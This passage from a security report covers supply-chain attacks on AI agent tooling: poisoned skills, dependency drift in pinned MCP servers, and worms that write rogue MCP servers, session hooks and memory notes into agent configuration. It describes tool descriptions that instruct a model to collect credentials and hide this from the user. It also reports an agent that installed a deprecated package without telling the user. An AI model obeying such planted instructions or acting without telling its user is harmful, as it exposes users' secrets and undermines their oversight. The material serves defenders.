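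The difference is probably due partly to what a scanner could read. The PyPI package contained the complete credential-stealing code, so a scanner could detect it from the file alone. The skills contained only a reference to a guide, which itself contained only a download command. To detect the attack, a scanner had to follow the reference and then either flag the command as suspicious or download the program.

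After 13 July, an easier way to find the skills would have been to search the listed skills for domains in public malware records. OSV's record of the PyPI package included getpaperclipp.com, the domain to which the package sent stolen credentials, and the setup guide used the same domain. The search would have exposed the guide almost three weeks before its removal, without anyone having to judge what the instructions meant. This method takes little effort and works only when an attacker reuses a domain, which attackers often do.

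The OSV record also reports that the attacker quickly checked whether stolen credentials worked. Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026), which reproduces the record of the second package, contains the same sentence, so both probably rest on one observation. Even so, the quick check suggests that somebody was examining the stolen data as it arrived, which would have left victims little time to replace their keys.

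Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. As with postmark-mcp, the removals did not delete copies on users' machines or in other repositories. On 1 September, Claude Code Marketplaces still had a page for the look-alike with an installation command, which would presumably have failed without the original repository.

Installing the skills did not necessarily run malicious code, because the agent first had to open the guide or use the trojanised software. Zenity recommends treating the machine and the agent as compromised if a loader or the data-stealing program ran. If the owner cannot rule that out, it recommends replacing the credentials that were accessible. Network logs are the best place to start checking, because every version sent its results to the same address.

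### How skills.sh and ClawHub handle changes

ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, tracks versions more closely than skills.sh does. Both sites scan skills automatically but attach the results to different things.

| | skills.sh | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| When a skill gets a new scan | When its folder's hash changes, with routine audits by outside companies | On publication and then daily |
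| What a scan result refers to | The skill's name, with the date of the audit | A particular release |
| Whether an install record includes the version | No | Yes, when the installer knows it |

The daily scans date from February 2026, when ClawHub began working with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that ClawHub approves skills that appear harmless, puts warnings on suspicious ones and blocks those it considers malicious. ClawHub's *skill-usage* page has a separate result for each release, which makes it harder for a new version to pass on an old version's verdict. According to ClawHub's *Telemetry*, the site also records the version in each install event. After an incident, it could therefore distinguish installs of a clean release from those of a malicious one, at least for users who were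 logged in.

Daily scanning can still miss a change on the attacker's server if the scanner reads only the skill's files. Unit 42 found malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. It also found earlier malicious skills whose scheduled updaters kept working after the user removed the skill.

Users of skills.sh have to check the date of an audit carefully. On 23 May, the site still displayed Gen Agent Trust Hub's *paperclip-create-agent* (2026), a 5 March audit of the genuine skill. The skill may not have changed in those eleven weeks, but users could not tell from the result alone. The directory's API returns the date and verdict of each audit, but not a hash of the audited files. With that hash, an installer could check whether the files had changed since the audit and ignore an outdated pass.

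skills.sh completely excludes a skill only if it fails every outside audit. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* says that the site hides skills flagged as malicious from its rankings and search results, and that the installer shows audit results before installation. To report a problem, skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* sends users to the skill's own GitHub repository. For the look-alike, that report would have gone to the attacker. The skills.sh documentation gives a separate Vercel contact for security issues.

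The skills.sh installer has gained better version controls since the attack. Skills CLI's *lock files* shows that the installer's earlier lockfile recorded a hash of the skill's folder but no commit, which identifies a particular state of the whole repository. The installer can use a hash to detect that files have changed, but not to find the old ones. On 6 September 2026 Vercel made it possible to install a skill from an exact commit. A release on 2 November added a frozen-lockfile option and changed the update check so that it reports new versions without installing them. Since 16 November, lockfile entries have also recorded the installed commit.

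A user who had pinned the look-alike to its 5 July commit would have kept the clean setup guide, including any guide in a neighbouring skill's folder, but pinning it on 12 July would have kept the malicious guide. The pin also covers only the skill's files, so each time an agent followed the pinned guide, it would still have downloaded whatever program the attacker's server offered that day.

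## Corelight's test: dependencies that changed under a pinned MCP server

A pinned MCP server can have a gap much like the one in a pinned Paperclip skill, but in the libraries it depends on, which the server's publisher usually did not write. James Lagermann of Corelight, which sells network-monitoring systems, found this in the company's lab and published the results on 10 November 2026 as *The supply-chain risk hiding in your MCP servers*.

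An administrator's workstation in the lab ran an MCP server pinned to one release. Nobody changed its configuration for five weeks, but in that time the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP software kit.

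These updates were apparently ordinary, since Lagermann describes drift rather than an attack. But a malicious release of any of the 23 could have arrived the same way. The workstation's MCP servers had access to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and connected to them over 1,600 times in one week.

### How a fixed release acquires new libraries

The workstation's AI assistants started their servers with uvx, the package runner for Python. Each configuration entry named an exact version, a release tag or a Git commit, so the administrator had already done what most advice on pinning asks for. The project behind one community server even had a lockfile with a hash for every package, but uvx skipped it. With the email server from the first section, the process would look like this:

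1. The configuration names version 1.4.0 of the email server, and uvx downloads exactly that version.
2. The package declares that it accepts any version of a web library from 2.1 up to 3.0.
3. On Monday the newest version in that range is 2.6. The runner installs it, along with everything else the server needs, in a folder called an environment, and keeps the folder in a cache.
4. Later starts reuse the cached environment, so nothing changes.
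5. On Wednesday the runner builds the environment again. The library's maintainers have released version 2.7 in the meantime, so the runner installs that.

The lockfile in the email server's repository may still list version 2.5 of the library, with its hash, but the runner never reads that file.

Caching hides how often this happens. Corelight's assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly reusing an existing environment. Even so, the cache held 19 builds of the same release and commit, about one every two days.

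Users of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, ran into a harmless version of the problem in August 2025, when an MCP server for Lean stopped working because uvx had updated one of the server's dependencies. In the chat archive of the Lean community (2025), one user suggested a stopgap, a separate file that held the MCP software kit at version 1.12.2. The server's developer then changed the declared dependency from "1.12.3 or later" to exactly 1.12.3 and told everyone to restart the server so that uvx would fetch the fix.

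Chen and colleagues found the same thing with npm. During their eleven-week test of published MCP servers, they had to reinstall four, using the recorded versions. Three tools then returned different error messages. The servers' MCP kit accepted two major versions of a library that checks inputs, and reinstalling brought in a version that worded its errors differently. Reworded errors do little harm, but an agent reads them like any other tool output, so a malicious library could use them to deliver instructions.

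It is harder to say how many servers have this problem. Corelight reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and found that 23 would fetch dependencies from a public registry if installed as recommended. Some of the 23 fetch them at every launch, while others do so only when someone installs the server or builds a container image, so their dependencies change far less often. The sample wasn't random. Lagermann told Help Net Security that every administrator he had talked to used at least one affected server, but he did not say how many he had talked to.

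Many users do not even pin the server itself. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a study of configurations for AI coding agents, found a package without a fixed version in 24.5% of the 1,063 setups that configured MCP. Some of the other setups probably pin the server but not its dependencies, as on Corelight's workstation.

### From "latest" to a container digest

Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* recommends replacing "latest" with an exact version, so that the server upgrades only when someone edits the number. This is good advice for the server's own package, but the libraries it depends on can still change. The table compares five ways to install the email server.

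| What the user fixes | Can the server's own code change? | Can its dependencies change? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the entry asks for "latest" | Yes, with any new release | Yes |
| Version 1.4.0 | No | Yes, within the declared ranges |
| A Git commit | No | Yes, within the declared ranges |
| A Git commit, installed from a lockfile with hashes | No | No |
| The digest of a container image | No | No |

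A commit hash fixes the file in which the server declares its dependencies, but that file may allow a range of versions, such as "2.1 up to 3.0". The hash does not cover the version the runner picks from that range. Pinning to a commit is still better than pinning to a release tag, because a project's owner can move a tag to a different commit. Docker pins the local servers in its catalogue to commits for a related reason.

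A container image packages a program with its libraries and parts of an operating system. Its digest is a hash of all these contents, so it fixes slightly more than a lockfile does. As with Git, the user has to name the digest rather than a tag, because the publisher can move a tag such as "1.4" to a new image. If the image's start command calls npx or uvx, the container also downloads packages each time it starts, and the digest doesn't cover them.

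None of these levels covers anything the server downloads while it runs, and users of a connector can't apply any of them.

Some tools described as "locks" record less than a full lockfile does. mcpguards' *mcp-lock* finds the MCP servers on a machine and records the version and hash of each one's npm package. Its documentation cites the March 2026 attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests, as a reason to do this. In that attack, a malicious version 1.14.1 reached projects that accepted any compatible release from 1.14.0 on. But if an MCP server had accepted axios releases in the same way, the hash of the server's own package would not have changed, and a check of that package alone would have passed.

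Corelight also tested a full freeze on five servers. The team pinned each server to a commit, installed it once from a lockfile with hashes, turned off update checks and had the assistants launch the installed program without a package runner. The assistants started the servers 457 times over the next two weeks, and each server's list of installed packages always matched the list from the first day.

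That result was almost guaranteed, since nothing in the setup was supposed to install anything. The trial still shows that the servers could run this way in daily work and that no forgotten updater was changing them. A list of packages would not reveal an edited file inside a package, or code that a server fetched and ran in memory.

### The chance of catching a three-hour release

Dependency drift becomes dangerous when an attacker gains the ability to publish a library that honest developers use. In *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, the security researcher Joe Desimone describes how this happened to LiteLLM, a Python package that connects applications to different language models. On 19 March 2026 a group called TeamPCP altered the automated build step that many projects use to run Trivy, a security scanner, and collected credentials from projects that ran it, including LiteLLM's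 publishing credentials. On 24 March the group used these to release versions of LiteLLM that stole login keys and cloud credentials.

MCP servers have many dependencies in common, so one hijacked library can reach many of them. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* explains that the packages hijacked in an earlier npm attack were indirect dependencies of the official MCP SDK for TypeScript, so any server built with that SDK could have installed them.

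Registries often remove malicious releases within hours, so a server is affected only if its runner builds a new environment during that time. Suppose the runner rebuilds once every 48 hours, about the rate in Corelight's cache, and a malicious release is available for three hours. The chance that a rebuild falls within that period is 3/48, or about 6%.

This estimate holds only if the time of the rebuild is unrelated to the time of the attack, the malicious version fits the server's declared range, and the runner chooses that version because it is the newest. The runner must also fetch directly from the public registry, with no waiting period and no lockfile.

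The next table varies the numbers. The first duration is how long researchers took to detect a malicious release of an npm package from the company Tensorlake on 8 October 2026, as Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports. npm removed the release later, so it was available for longer than that. The 11 hours come from Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, which describes malicious versions of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace on 29 October. Eight days is roughly how long the malicious versions of postmark-mcp were on npm.

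| Time the release is available | One server, rebuilt every 48 hours | At least one of 20 such servers | One server, rebuilt every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 0.4% | 7% | 0.03% |
| 3 hours | 6% | 72% | 0.4% |
| 11 hours | 23% | Over 99% | 1.5% |
| 8 days | 100% | 100% | 27% |

The column for 20 servers assumes that they rebuild independently. Each server has a 93.75% chance of avoiding the three-hour release, so the chance that all 20 avoid it is 0.9375^20, or 28%. If the servers run on office laptops that all rebuild at nine in the morning, usually none of them installs the release, but occasionally nearly all of them do.

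A server that checked the registry at every start would be much more exposed, because at 162 starts a week, an average three-hour period contains almost three starts. Caching therefore reduces the chance of installing a malicious release, but if one is installed, the cached environment can keep running it for another two days after the registry has removed the release.

The six per cent chance applies to one malicious release of one library. Nobody has published how many such releases affect a typical MCP server's dependencies each year, so the annual risk is unknown. It is probably small for most libraries, but a server with 69 packages is exposed to an attack on any of them. Help Net Security reported that a June 2026 worm on PyPI hit MCP-themed packages and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants, which suggests that attackers have noticed these users.

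### Waiting before accepting a release

A waiting period makes an installer ignore releases younger than a set age. In IT Brew's *Developer tips*, Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian recommends 24 to 72 hours. He would enforce this on a company's internal package mirror, so that employees could get only releases that are old enough, and would also require one-time approval for any package the company has not used before.

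Individual users can set their installer to skip recent releases. npm's `min-release-age` setting takes a number of days, and `exclude-newer` in uv, the program behind uvx, takes a date or a period such as one week. Both apply to dependencies as well as to the package the user names. Older versions of npm lack the setting and would install the newest release anyway, so a team that relies on it should check the npm version on each machine.

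A fixed date in exclude-newer also gives uvx users a rough substitute for a lockfile. If every rebuild can use only packages that existed on 1 November, it should install the same set each time. This would probably have stopped the drift on Corelight's workstation without any change to how the assistants launched their servers. The setting does not check hashes, though, and somebody has to move the date forward.

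If users wait before installing new releases, the earlier calculation counts only the time a malicious release stays available after the wait ends. A release that the registry removes after three hours never reaches a user who waits 24 hours. One that stays up for 30 hours is available to that user for six hours, so a user who rebuilds every 48 hours has a 12.5% chance of installing it. A three-day wait would have done almost nothing against an attack as long as postmark-mcp's, and it does not help against a dormant payload that nobody notices until its trigger fires.

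If everyone waited to install new releases, attacks that come to light only through their victims might go undiscovered, but many others would still be found because scanners examine new releases straight away. Desimone's tool follows the release feeds of npm and PyPI, downloads the old and new versions of a package without installing either, and asks a language model whether the differences look malicious. He built it on a Friday, and it flagged the axios release the following Monday night.

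The tool monitors only the 15,000 most downloaded packages. That list should include the popular libraries that MCP servers depend on but few of the servers, so delaying updates is likely to protect users better against a hijacked library than against a malicious update to an obscure server. Somebody still has to read an obscure server's updates to catch a malicious one.

### What freezing costs

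When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of them were security-sensitive. The team had installed the versions listed in the project's lockfile, which the project had not kept current. Users who install from someone else's lockfile depend on how often that person updates it.

An older package is not necessarily vulnerable, and the newest versions can have known flaws. The security company Bindfort, in *The MCP package looked clean. The installed tree did not*, reports checking 31 MCP server packages. A check of each server's own package found one known vulnerability across all 31. A scan of everything the package managers installed with them found 69, 36 of them rated high or critical. Eleven of the 31 installations accounted for all 69. These are a vendor's own counts, and a flaw in a library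 matters only if the server uses the affected part. Still, they show why a team that freezes a server has to scan the full set of packages.

The argument for freezing therefore depends on whether a new malicious release is a greater danger than an old flaw that an attacker can exploit. For a server on a laptop, a malicious release is often the more direct threat, because it runs as soon as the host starts the server. To exploit an old flaw, an attacker generally has to get hostile input to the vulnerable code first. That may not be difficult with an agent, because it reads web pages and messages that strangers write.

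#### Servers that nobody will patch

Some MCP servers have no newer version to move to. Glow Labs, the research team at security company Glow, studied transcripts of coding sessions in which an AI agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, one whose maintainers have told people to stop using it. In 98% of those sessions, the package's name appeared to come from the model's training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old package, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*.

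Glow looked only at sessions that involved a deprecated server, so the 98% figure describes where the server's name came from and doesn't measure how often agents choose such servers. However, the pattern appeared in several hosts and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In one example, a request to set up a GitHub server led the agent to an old reference server from Anthropic, although GitHub maintains its own.

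Glow found four high-severity flaws in these reference servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Malicious instructions on a page can make the agent start a different program instead of the browser. This lets the attacker run any command under the permission the user gave for browsing. The maintainers replied that they had archived the repository in May 2025 and no longer maintained it. Help Net Security reports no known attacks that use the flaws.

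The deprecated packages that Glow counted have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025. As with postmark-mcp, that number includes automated downloads, so it is a poor measure of how many people use them. The old GitHub server alone had 185,239 downloads in one week and has six owners, so its owners cannot delete it under npm's rules.

Pinning makes no difference to flaws of this kind. The abandoned server's code stays the same with or without a pin, but its dependencies can still change if it declares them as version ranges, so a user may be left with the server's unpatched flaws and still be exposed to harmful updates in its dependencies. Archiving a GitHub repository does not remove anyone's right to publish on npm, so an attacker who took over one of the six owners' accounts could presumably release a new version to everyone who had not pinned the old one.

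The owners could release a repair by the same route. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, considers this the only fix that would protect people who keep using the servers, though anyone who had pinned an exact version would have to change the pin to receive it. He is sceptical of warnings. In one session the agent looked the package up on npm, read that it was deprecated and installed it without telling the user. Many hosts let a company run its own check before the agent executes a command, and Cohen recommends using this check to refuse deprecated packages, since it does not depend on the agent's judgement.

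### A routine for re-locking

Lagermann advises users to follow each server's maintainers on when to update. For the servers he maintains himself, he checks for vulnerabilities every night and releases an update the next morning if he finds one. A team that uses other people's servers could work as follows:

1. **Find the servers.** The team searches every host's configuration for npx, uvx and "latest". There is no standard name for the file that lists an application's MCP servers, as *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) points out, so the search has to cover file contents and not just names. It replaces deprecated servers with the service owner's version where one exists.
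2. **Freeze each one.** It installs the server once from a lockfile with hashes and points the host at the installed program. If the project has no lockfile, or a very old one, the team creates its own with a waiting period of three days.
3. **Scan every night.** It compares the complete lockfile with public records of vulnerabilities and malware. This requires no new installation, so it carries none of the risk of an update.
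4. **Re-lock every month.** It creates a new lockfile, again with the three-day wait, and reviews the differences before anyone installs it. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, likewise recommends a fresh review each time a pin moves. The team then installs the new set on a test machine with installation scripts disabled, since the Tensorlake malware ran from such a script.
5. **Make exceptions for urgent fixes.** If the nightly scan finds a serious flaw that affects the server, the team updates only the package concerned, without the wait, after reading what changed. It should confirm the flaw in an independent record first, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.
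6. **Keep the old lockfiles.** They allow the team to go back to an earlier set, and after an attack they show which machines had the malicious version.

By the earlier estimate, re-locking monthly instead of rebuilding every 48 hours lowers the chance of installing a three-hour release from 6% to 0.4%, and the three-day wait removes most of the remaining risk. But a routine fix then takes about 18 days on average to arrive (half a month until the next re-lock, plus the three-day wait), compared with about one day under 48-hour rebuilds. That delay is acceptable for most bugs, and the fifth step covers the rest.

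The review takes the most work. At the rate Corelight observed, around 20 of a single server's packages get new versions each month, and few teams will read all of those changes line by line. They could have software compare the versions, as Desimone does, and save their own reading for the server's code, packages new to the lockfile and libraries that handle credentials. They could also run fewer servers. Glow suggests approving one per service, which would reduce both the monthly reading and the number of places where a malicious release could arrive.

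## Malware that writes itself into an agent's configuration

A malicious package that runs with the user's privileges can edit the files that control an AI agent, including the list of MCP servers, the commands that the host runs when a session starts and the instructions that the model reads. These edits remain after the user uninstalls the package or uses an old lockfile to restore earlier packages, and the host acts on them the next time it starts.

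In 2026 security companies found several worms with code for this kind of persistence. A worm is malware that spreads by itself. These worms spread by using stolen tokens to publish infected versions of other people's packages.

### SANDWORM_MODE: a rogue server after two to four days

Socket's *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis by a company that scans open-source packages, describes a worm in at least 19 npm packages in February 2026. Most of the packages had names that resembled those of popular tools, and three imitated Claude Code. One, suport-color, copied the name of a library that detects which colours a terminal can show, and it still did that job. On a developer's machine the attack ran in three steps:

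1. A program loaded the package. Within half a minute, hidden code collected npm tokens, passwords and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and sent the wallet keys to the attacker.
2. The code checked how long ago the user had installed the package. If the machine's waiting time had not yet passed, it stopped there. The waiting time was between 48 and 96 hours, and the code calculated it from the names of the machine and the user, so it differed from one machine to the next.
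3. The first time a program loaded the package after the waiting time, the code decrypted a second stage. This stage searched for more credentials, spread the worm and changed the settings of AI assistants.

The worm skipped its two-day delay on build servers, which compile and test software automatically. These servers often exist for only a few minutes, so many would have shut down before the delay ended.

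A developer who installed the package on Monday morning would have been exposed to the second stage from some point between Wednesday morning and Friday morning. Removing the package on Tuesday would have prevented the second stage, but the wallet keys would already have been stolen. A tester who waited exactly three days and loaded the package again would have had about an even chance of seeing the second stage. Making the test machine look like a build server would have revealed it sooner.

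The delay did not hide the package from scanners that read files. Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs points out that the malicious packages contained a large block of scrambled code that unpacked and ran itself, and that this alone was reason to flag them. In *SANDWORM_MODE*, Raj (2026) reports that his company's scanner flagged them two to five minutes after publication, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

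#### The server entry

The second stage created a hidden folder in the user's home directory, gave it an invented name such as dev-utils and put a small MCP server there. It then added the server to the configuration of every assistant it found, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf. The entry had the same form as one a user would add.

The server offered three tools with ordinary names, such as lint_check. Each tool's description contained instructions for the model to read login keys and cloud credentials, pass them to the tool as an extra input and hide this from the user. The WhatsApp demonstration also used tool poisoning, but here the malware connected the server itself, so the attacker did not have to persuade anyone to install it.

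Uninstalling suport-color would leave this server running, because the host starts it from the server's own folder. A scan for malicious packages could also miss the server, because it is a loose file that no package manager has recorded. Some hosts would ask for the user's approval before starting a newly added server, but malware with the user's privileges may also be able to edit the record of approvals.

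The server seems unfinished. Raj found that it saved the credentials to a local folder, but found no code in either stage that sent them elsewhere. Socket describes the folder as a staging area for later theft, which may have been the plan. Socket calls the worm a pre-release build because other functions were also switched off, whereas Raj calls the campaign operational. Both descriptions fit part of the evidence. The packages were public and stole wallet keys as soon as a program loaded them, but neither Raj nor Socket names a victim or reports an assistant that followed the instructions.

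#### The Git hooks

The worm also persisted through Git, the program developers use to track changes to code. Git can run a script, called a hook, before each commit or push, and it can copy a standard set of hooks into every new repository. The worm changed that standard set. According to Socket, it also installed hooks in up to 50 existing repositories.

One hook put the malicious dependency back into the project's package list when the developer next committed a change to that list, so committing the package's deletion could restore it. The other hook sent npm tokens and other secrets to the attacker at every push. To find these hooks, a defender has to check both Git's global template setting and each repository's hooks folder.

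### Settings files that travel with a repository

A second family of worms used the settings of coding assistants more directly. On 11 May 2026 TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, took over the release process of TanStack, a set of widely used JavaScript libraries. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) reports that the group published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, all with valid provenance attestations. The worm, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, then spread to other publishers. Silva's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* reports 373 malicious versions of 169 packages, including three packages with MCP in their names: cmux-agent-mcp, nextmove-mcp and @squawk/mcp.

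Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity decrypted the worm's code. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) shows that the worm wrote two settings files into a project's folder. One, for Claude Code, contained a session hook, a command that the host runs automatically at a set point in a session, in this case the start. The other, for the code editor Visual Studio Code, set a task to run whenever someone opened the folder.

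The Claude Code hook ran a script in the .vscode folder, and the Visual Studio Code task ran an identical script in the .claude folder. Deleting one script would have disabled only one of the two triggers.

This attack does not involve the model. The host runs the hook before the user has asked for anything, so even a model that refused every malicious instruction would not stop it. Snyk says the hook runs at every tool event, such as a file edit, but the decrypted settings file that Kurmi published sets it to run only when a session starts.

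#### Infection by opening a project

Project settings files are meant to be shared, and developers commonly store them in the repository with the code. The worm exploited this by committing its files to other repositories. The network company Akamai analysed a version of the worm's source code that appeared publicly on 12 May, but could not confirm that it was exactly the code used against TanStack. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, if the worm lacked the kind of token it needed to add an automated build job, it added its settings files to every branch it could find.

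Colleagues could then be infected without installing any malicious package. According to Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, when someone clones such a repository and opens it in Claude Code, the hook downloads a JavaScript runtime, searches more than 130 file locations for credentials and sends the results to the attacker. Nothing appears in the terminal while this happens.

Sonar describes a later wave, on 19 May, which began with a stolen npm account. Sonar calls it the first real attack designed to persist through coding agents, but Snyk dates the worm's first use of Claude Code's settings to 29 April, and SANDWORM_MODE appeared even earlier. Phoenix Security (2026) counted 645 malicious versions of 323 packages in the 19 May wave, and more than 2,500 GitHub repositories that the attackers created with stolen tokens.

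Those repositories are good evidence that the theft worked on a large scale, but the evidence for the session hooks is more limited. Kurmi ran an infected package on a GitHub build server and recorded it contacting the attacker's server and searching the build program's memory for secrets. He took the settings files from the decrypted code, and his live test did not show the hook firing on a laptop. It is clear what the hooks would do, but the number of developers whose sessions ran them is unknown.

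Defenders can look for the files by comparing each project's settings with their Git history on every branch. Even if the main branch is clean, the hook returns as soon as someone switches to an infected one. Snyk also suggests searching for commits under an author address that the worm used. The address imitates Anthropic's Claude application on GitHub, so defenders should check whether a matching commit is genuine before reverting it.

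#### The Python packages of June

In June a related worm called Hades reached PyPI. Its second wave began on 8 June and affected at least 29 packages, according to SecurityWeek. Corgea (2026) lists several with names aimed at MCP developers, including openai-mcp, langchain-core-mcp and ray-mcp-server. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 23 new package versions in addition to 37 reported earlier. The companies' totals differ partly because some count packages and others count versions or files.

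SecurityWeek reports that the packages in the first wave contained a file that runs whenever Python starts. The file runs even if no program loads the malicious package. If several MCP servers share one Python installation, starting any of them would run the file. Separate environments, such as those uvx creates, should confine the file to the server it was installed with.

TechNadu's *New PyPI Wave in Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Campaign* lists the settings of AI developer tools among the places Hades searched for credentials. The published accounts do not report that Hades also wrote to those settings, as the May worm did. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports Socket's advice to check for executable .pth startup files and for recent downloads of Bun, the runtime these worms use. Deleting the whole Python environment is simpler than removing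 individual files from it.

### Everything that can bring an attack back

The worms used only some of the places where an attack can persist. The table also lists places that other attacks in this report used or could use.

| What remains | What reloads it | How a defender finds it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server entry | The host, each time it starts | Read the server list of every host, and question entries that start a file in a hidden folder |
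| Session hook or editor task | The host or editor, at the start of a session or when a folder opens | Compare settings files with their history, on all branches |
| Git hook | Git, at a commit or push | Check the global template setting and each repository's hooks |
| Instruction or memory file | The host, when it prepares the model's context | Read the text and find out who or what added it |
| Copied skill | The agent, when a task matches | List the skills of the user and of each project, and compare them with recorded hashes |
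| Package cache | The next build or server start | Empty the cache and install again from a reviewed lockfile |
| Background service | The operating system, at login or restart | List the user's services and compare them with a clean machine |
| Access token | The attacker, from any computer | Review the tokens and authorised applications at each service |

#### Instructions and memories

Many hosts read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and some let the agent save notes for later sessions. Suppose the email server from the first section has a poisoned description, and the agent obeys it by saving a note that supplier invoices should always be copied to an outside address. When the user discovers the attack and removes the server, the note remains, and the agent reads it in the next session alongside the user's real preferences.

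A malicious note in an agent's memory file contains no code and starts no program, so malware scanners have little to detect. File fingerprints are also of limited use, because a memory file is supposed to change. The best clue is where the note came from. If the host recorded when each note was written and which tools' text was in the context at the time, a user could delete everything the agent wrote while the malicious server was connected. Without that record, someone has to read every note and judge whether the user ever gave those instructions.

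The 2026 worms used a more dependable method than the cross-session attacks that Liu and colleagues describe. Socket, Kurmi and Akamai describe the worms writing files including hooks and server entries, but no memory files. A hook runs every time, whereas a model may not act on a note saved in memory.

Deleting a skill from the user's own folder does not delete a copy in a project's repository or stop a scheduled updater of the kind Unit 42 found.

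#### Caches and tokens

In the TanStack attack, malicious files sat in a build cache for almost eight hours without any visible effect. On the morning of 11 May, the attacker submitted a pull request, and one of TanStack's automated checks ran its code. The code saved a poisoned package store in the project's shared build cache, under the name that the release process would later look up. It could work out this name in advance from the project's public lockfile. According to Snyk, the cache entry dates from 11:29, and the release process loaded it at 19:15.

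For nearly eight hours, the malicious files were only in the cache, so a reviewer of TanStack's source code would have found nothing wrong. A package runner's cache, like the one on Corelight's workstation, can also contain malicious files that a source code review would miss, though on a smaller scale.

Unlike everything else in the table, tokens need nothing on the victim's machine. An attacker who has copied a GitHub token can use it until someone revokes it or it expires. Kurmi shows that the May worm also contained code to create a new npm token with the victim's stolen password. That token would still work if the owner revoked only the ones they remembered.

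Agents add two places where secrets accumulate. VentureBeat notes that the worm collected MCP configuration files, which hold the keys to outside services, from Claude and Kiro, another coding assistant. Snyk found that it also took Claude Code's saved session histories. These may include a password that a developer pasted into a conversation months earlier, so its owner has to replace it as well.

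Removing a connector from the host stops the host from using it, but the publisher may still have the access that the user granted at sign-in. The user has to revoke that access separately through the connected service, such as the mail provider for a mail connector.

### Why monitoring missed most of it

In July the security company CrowdStrike published *Denying the Worm* (2026), which describes an attempt to detect SANDWORM_MODE by its behaviour on customers' machines. CrowdStrike's engineers examined 14 behaviours. Nine produced some usable signal, but only two were distinctive enough for an alert that customers would see.

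This malware is hard to detect because coding assistants also legitimately edit configuration files, start programs and call outside services, and build servers routinely publish packages and push commits. The detections that worked flagged very specific actions by JavaScript programs, involving files or commands that such programs rarely use.

The long delay could also make a suspicious change harder to trace to the package. A monitoring system might connect the change with a package installed a minute earlier, but here the gap was two to four days, and CrowdStrike warns that a company may not keep the relevant records that long.

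The result of two out of 14 comes from one company, using its own standard for false alarms, and a team with fewer machines could accept a lower standard. A small team could also avoid judging behaviour by keeping a list of approved MCP servers, hooks and Git settings and checking every machine against it each night. These settings rarely change, so a new entry would stand out even if the program that wrote it looked normal.

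### Limiting what a package can reach

A sandbox and narrow credentials work even if nobody recognises the malware, because they limit what any program run with them can do. The next table compares two ways to run the email server. The first is an ordinary local server with full access to the mailbox. The second runs in a sandbox that contains only its own folder and allows connections only to the mail provider. Its token lets it send mail but not read it.

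| Could malicious code in the server... | Ordinary server | Sandboxed server with a send-only token |
|---|---|---|
| read login keys in the home directory? | Yes | No |
| add an MCP server, a hook or a background service? | Yes | No |
| connect to the attacker's own server? | Yes | No |
| read the user's old email? | Yes | No |
| send email in the user's name? | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the permission that the tool needs for its job, and postmark-mcp used only that permission. A sandbox is much more useful against the worms than against postmark-mcp or Deadbugz, because almost everything the worms did to persist required access to files that an email server never needs.

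These worms ran when someone installed a package or first loaded it, so starting the sandbox only with the installed server would be too late. If the host starts the package runner inside the sandbox, the download and installation happen there too.

Coding assistants are harder to confine because they need to write to the project folder, where the May worm put its settings files. A sandbox for a coding assistant should make the .claude, .vscode and Git hooks folders read-only and ask the user before anything changes them. Network restrictions have a similar gap, because the worm could send stolen data through GitHub, which Snyk notes almost every build server is allowed to contact.

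#### Tokens that can do less

SANDWORM_MODE could not publish to npm with a stolen token if the registry required a second factor, such as a code from the owner's phone. Socket found that the worm stopped at that point. The May worm searched for tokens exempt from this requirement. A publisher with no exempt tokens would have blocked both worms from publishing this way.

TanStack's release process could request a short-lived npm token for publishing, so it did not depend on a stored one. The malicious code took that token from the build server's memory. Snyk recommends giving permission to request such a token only to the job that publishes. TanStack's tests failed and the normal publishing step never ran. If only a separate job that depended on those tests had held the permission, that job would not have started, and the malicious code would have had no publishing token to take.

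This arrangement would not stop malware that altered the package during a successful build, because the publishing job would then release the altered package. It still reduces the attacker's options, and the project only has to change its build settings.

### The order of recovery

Revoking a stolen token, the usual first response, could destroy the files of a Mini Shai-Hulud victim. The worm installed a background service called gh-token-monitor, which checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, Snyk reports, the service deleted the user's home directory. The worm also created a new npm token with a description that threatened the same thing. The monitoring code that Snyk and Kurmi describe uses the GitHub token, so the npm threat may be false, but a victim has no reason to test it.

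A safe recovery goes in this order:

1. **Isolate.** Disconnect the machine from every network. Do not open its projects in an agent or code editor, because this may run the hook again. A plain text viewer is enough to inspect the settings.
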